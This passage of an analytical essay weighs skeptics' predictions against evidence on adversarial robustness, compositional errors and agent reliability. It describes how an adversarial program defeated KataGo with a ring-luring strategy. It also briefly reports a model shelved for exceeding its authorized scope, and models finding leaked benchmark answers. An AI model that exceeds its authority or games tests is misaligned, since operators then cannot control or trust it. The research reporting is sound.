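If $p$ is 95 percent, a classifier with 99 percent ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 percent accurate with or without the attack. This conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy remains even with unlimited data, but it depends on the proof's assumptions that the strong feature is imperfect and that the attacker can reverse all the weak ones.

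The evidence for such a conflict in real photographs is mixed. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. But accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images rose between 2018 and 2024, so the early networks were far from the best possible compromise. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that even the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes differed by more than twice the largest change an attacker is allowed to make. A classifier could therefore in principle be both accurate and robust on these images, though training may not find one.

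Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting data smoothly takes more parameters than merely fitting it. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. A network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit $n$ examples, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in each example. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, $nd$ is around 150 million, which some current networks exceed. For 500 million synthetic images it is about 1.5 trillion, far more than any network in the table has. The true requirement could be much lower, because realistic images don't vary freely in all 3,072 dimensions.

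Bubeck and Sellke assume that the labels contain noise, that the network fits the training data more closely than the noise warrants, that its parameters aren't extremely large, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a condition on how they are spread out. Their theorem gives only a necessary condition for robustness, so a network with enough parameters could still be fragile. If its assumptions roughly hold, the theorem supports building larger models. Of the three results, only the one by Tsipras and colleagues implies that robustness would remain limited however much data and computation developers used.

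### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, so its failures under attack can't be explained by a general lack of skill, as an image classifier's might be. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. The second program was generally a poor player that human amateurs could beat.

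The attacking program won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo judged the ring safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help. Exploiting the weakness didn't require imperceptible changes or a computer's precision.

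KataGo combines a neural network with a handwritten search through possible moves, so it is the general type of hybrid that Marcus recommends. More search made the attack less effective but didn't stop it. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won about 72 percent of games.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to fix the weakness. KataGo's developers had already added hand-made positions with such rings to its training. Tseng's team also trained KataGo against a series of attackers, each targeting the latest defenses, and built a version with a vision transformer. The first two defenses worked well against the original attack. But new attackers trained against each defended program won 91 percent of games against the one trained on hand-made positions, 81 percent against the one trained on repeated attacks, and 78 percent against the transformer.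 Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

These results are strong evidence for tail claims about attackers. Go has fixed rules, complete information and an unlimited supply of training games, so a known weakness should be easy to remove. However, the attackers could play a huge number of games against a program that never changed, while a human champion who lost to a strange strategy would start to adapt after the first defeat.

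### Was robustness neglected?

A defender of deep learning would be partly right to reply that the two records reflect priorities more than difficulty, since companies spent heavily on average performance and very little on robustness. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, around 10,000 times as many as Bartoldson's record run. Companies also have a reason not to adopt existing defenses, because the most robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4 percent of ordinary images, compared with 0.5 percent for the best standard classifier.

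Researchers have worked on the problem, however. RobustBench counted more than 2,000 papers on it by 2020, and by 2021 forecasters were predicting future robust accuracy. More money might not have been enough either. The $10^{30}$ operations in Bartoldson's projection are about 50,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4, and the projection is for a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. Because robustness has been neglected, we can't know how much a serious effort would achieve, but the known methods give little reason to expect that robustness would have kept pace with average performance.

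### People can be fooled too

The other objection is that people also make mistakes on inputs designed to fool them. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures so that a group of image classifiers would mislabel them, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong label. This shows some overlap between human and machine errors, but people usually label such pictures correctly when they can look for longer.

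Bartoldson and colleagues found that people misclassify some attacked images even without a time limit. They gave the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had got wrong to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. Assuming people would get all the other attacked images right, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46 percent, close to the plateau that the scaling formula predicted. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or had replaced it with a convincing picture of something else. In 39 percent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If an attacked image of a horse looks like a different animal to everyone, the network arguably hasn't made an error by labeling it as that animal.

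The invalid images lower the highest score anyone should expect, but they barely change the gap between people and the network. On all the images, people scored 90.46 percent and the network 73.71, a difference of 16.75 points. Without the invalid images, the scores were 96.46 and 79.49 percent, a difference of 16.97. The exact numbers are uncertain because only three people took part, all from the research team.

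In a study by Zimmerli and colleagues, six volunteers identified more than 93 percent of pictures under even the heaviest geometric mask, while most of the models tested on the same task often became much less accurate under the lightest one. One ResNet50, a common convolutional network, did much better on masked pictures after being trained on them. The improvement extended to new arrangements of the mask but not to new colors.

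Both comparisons are probably biased in people's favor. The attackers designed the images to fool networks, whose gradients they could compute, and nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain. A fair comparison would need an attacker who could search for human mistakes just as efficiently, and people might do much worse in it. Still, brains are hard to attack this way, and that is a real advantage of using a person rather than a network today.

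## Errors in combining steps and parts

A compositional error is a failure to combine steps or parts that the system handles correctly one at a time. Making a task a little longer is often enough to cause one, so nobody has to search for a failing input as an attacker does. Skeptics were predicting compositional errors decades before deep learning became the dominant approach in the field.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who understands certain combinations can also understand others made of the same parts. A person who knows "run", "jump" and "run twice" also understands "jump twice". They held that neural networks learn associations, so a network that has learned "run twice" is not guaranteed to handle "jump twice". *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning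 neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) describes the two main replies: that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, and that networks with better architectures are more systematic.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about what an architecture guarantees, so a high score doesn't refute it. If a network combined parts perfectly after the right training, they could answer that the training, not the architecture, was responsible. A testable prediction has to specify which networks will fail which test.

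### "Jump twice"

Lake and Baroni built such a test with SCAN, a miniature language of commands. For example, the correct translation of "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Their recurrent networks did almost perfectly when the test commands were a random sample, but badly when the commands needed longer action sequences than any in training. The networks failed on these partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the output to have the right length, the best network's score rose from 20.8 to 60.2 percent, which is still poor.

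Another of Lake and Baroni's experiments is closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. In training, the networks saw "jump" only on its own, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The best network translated 1.2 percent of the combined "jump" commands correctly. Adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training set raised the score on the rest to 38.3 percent, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4 percent. The networks learned to combine the new verb gradually, from examples, whereas a person who knows what "twice" means needs none.

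Even networks that did well could make odd errors. In a version of the experiment that left combinations of "turn left" out of training, the best network got 90.3 percent right. Another network did almost as well, yet it could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Five years later, a prompt was enough to solve SCAN. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 eight examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones and 14 examples of how to translate short commands. The model split each new command, translated the smallest piece, and used that answer to translate the next. It got 99.7 percent of the long commands right, compared with 16.2 percent when it had the same 14 translation examples but did no splitting.

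The model had probably not memorized the answers, since it would then have done better when the commands were not split. But people had done some of the work for it. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) notes that eight examples of splitting are enough because a grammar of only 20 rules generates all the commands, and Zhou and colleagues chose their translation examples to cover the meaning of every word. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) had already argued that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalization.

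The same technique was also tested on a less tidy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, so that "thinking, machine" gives "ge". Its accuracy fell from 94 percent for four words to 74 percent for twelve. The model rarely picked the wrong letter from a word. Most of its errors came from dropping or doubling a letter while joining them, which makes them compositional errors in the strict sense.

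In 2023, Lake and Baroni addressed the problem themselves by training a network specifically to combine parts. They used a standard transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with no added symbolic components. In each training episode, the network saw a few examples from a new, randomly generated language and had to interpret new instructions in it. Word meanings changed between episodes, so memorizing them was useless, and the network had to learn to work out a word's meaning and then use it in combinations.

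On a similar task with invented words, 25 people gave the fully systematic answer 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.4 percent for the network when it sampled its answers. On SCAN's "jump" test, the network's error rate was 0.22 percent, while the same architecture with ordinary training had an error rate of 99.27 percent. However, the network got every command with a longer action sequence wrong.

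Lake and Baroni present the network as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and it shows that an ordinary network can be systematic. It also supports a narrower reading of the 1988 argument, because they acknowledge that the ability came from the training data and isn't inherent in the architecture. The claim that standard networks can't manage "jump twice" is false, but the weaker claim that they fail at it without suitable training or prompting has held up better, at least for networks like those of 2018.

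### Multiplication and logic puzzles

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied tasks with more steps. They treated long multiplication as a graph in which each node is a small operation, such as multiplying two digits or carrying a number, and each arrow passes a result to the operation that uses it. They did the same for logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and owns which pet. Researchers can use the graph to measure how much a model must combine to solve a problem, and to see where a calculation went wrong.

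ChatGPT scored 55 percent and GPT-4 scored 59 percent when multiplying two three-digit numbers. As the numbers grew longer, up to five digits each, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Accuracy on logic puzzles fell similarly as the puzzles included more houses and attributes.

To find out whether the models just needed more training, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every intermediate step didn't change that, and neither did a $50,000 run that continued long after its scores had leveled off.

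Their explanation is that the models matched pieces of a problem to pieces they had seen before. This is supported by the finding that the partial calculations behind correct answers appeared in the training data more often than those behind wrong ones. When a trained model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size it had not practiced, 82.3 percent of its written workings contained at least one mistake, which suggests that it didn't get the answers from the working. The first digit of a product depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers, and the last digit only on their last digits, so a model can guess both without doing the whole calculation. The middle digits depend on nearly all the digits of both numbers, and the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that models have particular trouble with them.

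Models have improved since then, but mainly when they can write at length before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested multiplication at different settings and counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

| Model | Little or no written reasoning | Maximal written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
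| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% |

Dziri and colleagues used different problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The newer scores still count against one conclusion of *Faith and Fate*, that telling a model to work step by step can't overcome the basic difficulty of producing text in order, because GPT-5 also produces its text in order. The likely difference is that the newer models have had reinforcement learning on long written solutions, whereas GPT-3 had only copied the format of a worked answer.

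Without written reasoning, models can now multiply numbers about one digit longer than before. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that when models have to answer immediately, most get more than 90 percent of three-digit multiplications right, but even the best can't do five-digit ones. A model that can run code has no such limit in practice. The prediction that language models can't multiply is therefore wrong for models that can run code, nearly wrong for GPT-5 when it can write out its reasoning, and still right for five-digit numbers when a model has to answer immediately.

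### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which they tested models that already had this training in long written reasoning on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. The Tower of Hanoi with $n$ discs takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. Checker Jumping, in which $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap ends along a line with one empty space, takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked every move, and each model made 25 attempts at each size.

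The models did well on small puzzles, worse on medium ones, and solved almost none of the large ones. As the puzzles neared the size where the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were far below their length limits. In another test, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. It still failed at about the same size.

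*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, appeared within days. Its best objection is that the Apple group tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which has no solution, and scored the models as having failed. Lawsen also argued that long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi come close to the limit on a model's output, and that models sometimes stop on purpose. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

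Lawsen's own arithmetic weakens the point about output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for the 12-disc solution, and as he acknowledges, most models failed before nine discs. He then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that the models can state the method as code, though the program is a standard exercise in programming courses. The Apple result was about carrying out a method, which the computer running the program would do in Lawsen's test.

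Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that each side had been right about one of them. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the model the current position and asked for only a few moves at a time, so that output length would not limit it. It still began to fail at about eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they did worse, struggling with as few as four discs. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

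On solvable River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model. However, the unsolvable puzzles don't explain all the failures in the Apple study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, although it almost always completed the 31 moves for five discs in Tower of Hanoi.

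### Whether errors must accumulate

LeCun's argument about tokens would predict failures like these for any long task. His formula, $(1-e)^n$, assumes that errors are independent, every step has the same error rate $e$, and nobody catches an error.

Suppose instead that the system checks each step and catches and corrects a share $r$ of its errors. The chance of finishing correctly is then

$$P = \big(1 - e(1-r)\big)^n$$

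If checking removes 95 percent of the errors, the error rate falls to 0.05 percent per step, and the system completes 1,000 steps about 61 percent of the time, compared with 0.004 percent without checks. But this type of checking only postpones the decline. The system can take 20 times as many steps with the same chance of success, and at 10,000 steps it succeeds less than 1 percent of the time.

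The result changes more if the system can go back and repair an old error. Dziri and colleagues include this possibility in a proof about repeated steps. Let $s_n$ be the chance of being on the right track after $n$ steps, and let $c$ be the chance, at each step, of getting back on track after an error. Then

$$s_n = (1-e)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

Over many steps, $s_n$ approaches $c/(c+e)$. If $e$ is 1 percent and $c$ is 10 percent, $s_n$ levels off at about 91 percent. It declines exponentially toward zero only if $c$ is close to zero. Dziri and colleagues think it reasonable to assume a very small $c$, because they have in mind a model that gets a correct result from a wrong intermediate value by chance. A model that rereads its work and starts again when something looks wrong could have a much higher $c$.

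Apple's study gives some evidence about how well models recover from errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning on moderately hard puzzles often contained several wrong solutions followed by a right one, but on the hardest puzzles the model tended to stay with an early wrong answer. If that pattern is general, $c$ is high on easy tasks and falls toward zero as tasks get harder, so LeCun's formula underestimates accuracy on easy tasks but is roughly right about hard ones.

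The assumption of a constant $e$ also looks wrong. If $e$ were constant, a model's first mistake should come after about the same number of moves whether the tower has 10 discs or 12. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs and went wrong before move 50 with 12.

The formula also supports an optimistic argument where it applies. A system has an even chance of completing roughly $0.69/e$ steps without error, so cutting the error rate from 1 to 0.1 percent raises that number from about 69 to about 690. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would appear as a rise from 99 to 99.9 percent, which is easy to dismiss. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measures long execution directly, on a synthetic task, for models with and without written reasoning. The measurement is clean because the task's designers fix the procedure and can check every step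 by computer. But a fixed procedure leaves out much of what makes a long job difficult for people, such as deciding what to do next or noticing that the goal was a bad one.

Also in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported that a system built from language models had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They handled each move in a separate call to a model and chose it by a vote among several answers. Voting can make errors much rarer. If a model gets a move wrong 1 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of seven answers is wrong about once in three million moves, and a run of a million moves succeeds about 70 percent of the time.

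The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because the solution follows a known rule, the problem divides into tiny steps of the same type, and each step depends only on the current position and the last move. As with Minerva, voting can't fix an answer that the model usually gets wrong. The result refutes the claim that systems built on language models can't carry out very long procedures, but not the claim that they will fail at long jobs that nobody has divided up for them.

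### The bet on pictures

Models can also make errors in combining parts without a long sequence of steps, as when they generate pictures. In June 2022, image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander expected a few more months of research to solve most such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence, and offered to bet.

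*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander's account of what followed, gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. One prompt described a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder. Another asked for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win $100 if at least three prompts each produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail.

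Alexander claimed victory that September in a post called *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that the details were wrong. Staff at the data-labeling company Surge AI judged the pictures and accepted one of the three prompts that Alexander had counted as successes. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, for instance, and the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024, Surge AI tested DALL-E 3, which got two prompts right. The company said it was still confident that a model would pass by 2025.

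Later in 2024, a LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave it three. On June 1, 2025, a reader had ChatGPT-4o draw all five scenes, and it got each right on the first try. The agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled that Alexander had won.

The bet's terms were easier to meet than they appear. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in five would have an 89 percent chance of getting at least one correct picture in ten tries, and a 99 percent chance of doing so for three or more of the prompts. The bet therefore tested whether a model could combine the parts at all, not whether it did so reliably. ChatGPT-4o did much better than the terms required, but a model with a 55 percent success rate would still succeed five times in a row about one time in 20.

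In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet but repeated his objection that success on published examples doesn't show mastery of the whole class they come from. He asked ChatGPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander himself had found that the model got some details wrong when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven with a key.

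Marcus attributes these failures to a limitation inherent in language models. Alexander compares the models to a person who hears a long description once and can't keep all of it in mind, though he admits that he can't prove this. Both explanations predict that models will fail on sufficiently complicated prompts, but they differ on whether the number of parts a model can handle will keep rising. That number rose between 2022 and 2025.

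### Which survivors could still fail

Many of the surviving claims about combination take the form "models fail when the task gets long enough". Without a specified length, this is a weak tail claim, like the one about multiplying large numbers. Specifying a length makes it a ceiling claim, and most of those have proved wrong. Models have passed SCAN's long commands, three-digit multiplication and the five pictures. A claim about eight discs, without code or voting, did hold for the reasoning models of 2025, but it has no date and concerns a puzzle that a model can solve by writing a few lines of code.

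Someone could use LeCun's formula to make a strong tail claim by measuring $e$ on single steps and predicting the failure rate at 1,000 steps before running the test. The formula fails as a general law about language models because it leaves out checking and repair.

Marcus has come closest to a strong claim. He found half a dozen clear failures of combination in ChatGPT-4o in less than an hour, and predicted that such counterexamples "will still be easy to find at the end of 2027". The prediction has a date and a rough method of choosing inputs, which is to have a determined person search for an hour. Marcus didn't define "easy to find", though a tester could reasonably take it to mean half a dozen failures within that hour. He also didn't say whether the model may have several tries at each picture or check its own work. If those details were settled in advance, the prediction could clearly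 turn out false.

It has more than a year to run, and image models have improved in the meantime. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle with a police car in pursuit. In 2022 Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut as an example of what image generators couldn't draw. The model also added an unrequested road sign that read "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". One picture chosen for posting doesn't show how often the model fails, and an hour of searching by Marcus would be a much harder test.

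## Rare and inconsistent errors in ordinary use

Most people who use a model send it ordinary requests rather than attacking it or looking for pictures it can't draw. They want to know how often the result will be wrong. In an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, the most common concern was unreliability, including invented facts and the work of checking for them. Both sides agree that ordinary errors become rarer as average scores rise, but they disagree about how quickly this happens and which errors remain.

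### A toy model of rare cases

A toy model illustrates how average error can fall while most unusual cases stay unlearned. It doesn't describe any real network. Suppose the world consists of infinitely many separate cases, ranked from most to least common, and case $i$ turns up with probability

$$p_i = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{1}{i^2}$$

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Case 1 turns up 61 percent of the time, and case 1,000 about once in 1.6 million times. The system learns a case the first time it appears in training and gets every case it hasn't seen wrong. After $n$ random training examples, its expected error is the total probability of the cases it has missed:

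$$e(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} p_i\,(1-p_i)^n \approx \frac{0.69}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 10,000 examples, the system has seen about 140 different cases and gets 0.69 percent of random questions wrong. With a million examples, it has seen about 1,400 cases and gets 0.07 percent wrong, a tenth as many. But infinitely many cases remain unseen, and a tester who asks about case 10,000 still has a more than 99 percent chance of getting a wrong answer.

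In this model, weak tail claims are always true, but strong ones can become false as training examples are added, and how soon depends on how the tester picks the inputs. "More than 0.5 percent of random questions will go wrong" is true with 10,000 training examples and false with a million. "The system will get case 10,000 wrong" probably stays true until there are about 100 million.

The model is a special case of one in Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). If case $i$ has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the average error after $n$ examples falls roughly as $n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. The toy model has $\alpha = 1$, so its error is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, rare cases make up far more of the total, and a hundred times as much data cuts the error by only about a third. Hutter also tested word classification on the text of a real book,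 where $\alpha$ was close to zero. A power law fitted the learning curve fairly well, but with more data the error fell faster than the fitted curve, because a book contains only a finite number of words.

Progress is slow because of how the cases are distributed, and the same learner would do much better if they were closer to equally common. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the formula for $K$ equally common cases, where the unlearned share after $n$ examples falls as $e^{-n/K}$. With 1,000 such cases, 10,000 examples would reduce the error to about 0.005 percent.

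Real language models may resemble Hutter's learner in some ways. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that a network learns knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, the most often useful first. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, so does the fall in average loss, which would explain the scaling laws OpenAI reported in 2020. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this on toy datasets. They also used a language model's gradients to sort its behavior into skills, and tentatively found that the frequencies roughly followed the power law their theory required. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests a correction, that networks learn many chunks gradually and in parallel rather than one at a time.

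The toy model underestimates generalization. Its learner never works out a rule, so knowing cases 1 to 9,999 does not help it with case 10,000. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) discusses artificial data generated by layers of hidden rules. A network's error on this data stays high until it has enough examples to infer the rules, then drops quickly. The best models of 2026 can also finish games they have never seen. The toy model is therefore a better guide to isolated facts, such as the opening date of a provincial museum, than to cases that follow from a general rule.

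### Success on every attempt

A model can also fail on a request that it handled correctly a minute earlier. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test in which a model acts as a customer service agent, introduced a measure of this called pass^k. It is the probability that a model succeeds at a task on all of $k$ independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. If a model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, then over $T$ tasks

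$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^{\,k}$$

In 2024 the best models on τ-bench, such as GPT-4o, solved fewer than half the tasks when given one attempt. When given eight attempts at each retail task, they succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, a measure called pass^8. Consistency matters most to a company that gets the same request from many customers, since an agent with a low pass^8 may grant one customer a refund and refuse it to the next.

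Two benchmarks report the measure for recent models. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) covers financial auditing, with eight attempts per task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. A program checked whether the company's records ended up correct, with no unwanted changes.

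| Benchmark | Model | One attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FinancialAuditBench* (8 attempts) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% |
| | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |
| Li and colleagues (20 attempts) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
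| | GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% |

These drops are large, but they would be much larger if every task were equally hard. Claude Opus 5.5 would then pass all eight attempts on only 5 percent of tasks ($0.69^8$). It actually did so on 44 percent because its failures are concentrated on some of the tasks. It solved 87 percent of the audit tasks at least once in eight attempts, so it failed about 13 percent every time and had mixed results on about 43 percent.

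Average scores don't determine consistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 have almost the same average on the audit tasks, but Gemini solves 18 percent of the tasks every time, while Kimi solves none of them every time. Gemini also solves more tasks every time than GPT-6 Astra does, although Astra's average is 16 points higher.

Astra looks very different on the tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark. OpenAI's average score rose by 12 points from GPT-5.2 to Astra, while the share of tasks solved on all 20 attempts quadrupled. This clearly contradicts the idea that reliability hardly improves as models get better, though the audit results show that the same pattern doesn't hold for every kind of work.

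The best models are already very consistent on some well-specified tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models five times each on tasks that involve a series of requests to other programs. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once varied by only seven points across the models, but the share it solved all five times ranged from 42.2 to 86.1 percent. The leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when they had to succeed five times instead of once. Wan and colleagues work for Postman, which sells software for this kind of task, but they released the answers and more than 44,000 transcripts, so anyone can check the results.

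They also found that on the longest jobs, excluding some that no model had passed, 77 percent of failed runs had made all the right changes and went wrong only in reporting the answer at the end. Li and colleagues found the opposite problem in runs that took valid actions and ended normally but left the company's records wrong. Errors in the final report may be easy to fix, but wrong records are worse because the person who made the request has no reason to suspect a problem.

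A model can be inconsistent even when its average score stays the same. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how models operate parts of a computer interface, ran GPT-5 mini twice on the same 278 tasks. The model scored 52.5 percent both times, but the outcome changed on 17.3 percent of the tasks, with equal numbers of new failures and new successes.

### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

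Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton have made the broadest attempt to compare the two trends. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used GAIA's 165 open-ended questions, which require browsing the web and using files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times and, where possible, turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words. Outcomes still varied because of factors such as rounding differences and the number of other requests a server was handling.

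They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with 20 percent probability, and changed details such as date formats. They scored robustness by dividing accuracy under each change by ordinary accuracy. For predictability, they prompted each model to rate its confidence in its work. *Calibration* measures whether a model that reports 80 percent confidence is right 80 percent of the time. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability.

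They concluded that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy had brought only small improvements in reliability. Calibration and compliance with rules had improved noticeably. Models already handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when someone rephrased the request. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

The comparison is not entirely clear because accuracy and reliability are measured on different scales. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80 percent across the 15 models, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Weak models already have high reliability scores, so reliability has less room to rise. Their scores are high partly because a model that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate of the 15 has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

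Figures for two OpenAI models on the airline tasks show how much the scale matters. They come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
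| Tasks without a rule violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Accuracy rose by 19 points, closing 48 percent of its gap to a perfect score, and reliability rose by 0.08, closing about 40 percent of its gap. By this measure, reliability lagged only slightly. Consistency of outcomes closed only 17 percent of its gap, so the claim that reliability lags is much better supported for consistency than for the overall score. The claim is also better supported on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

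The study's first version used a mistaken formula that gave every task that wasn't perfectly consistent a score of zero, which exaggerated the problem. Rabanser and colleagues also found that models could find the GAIA answers, including in online copies of the test, and blocked the routes they had identified. The general trend remained after both corrections. But 26 airline tasks are a small sample, and the newest models in the study predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

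Rabanser and colleagues exclude rule violations from the overall score because an average would hide the failures of a model that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent. On the airline tasks, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which, according to The Wall Street Journal, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. This partly matches skeptics' predictions, since a company held back a very capable model because it couldn't depend on it. But Marcus's argument about outliers concerns models that fail because a situation is unlike their training data, and a model may exceed its authority even when it interprets the situation correctly.

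### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

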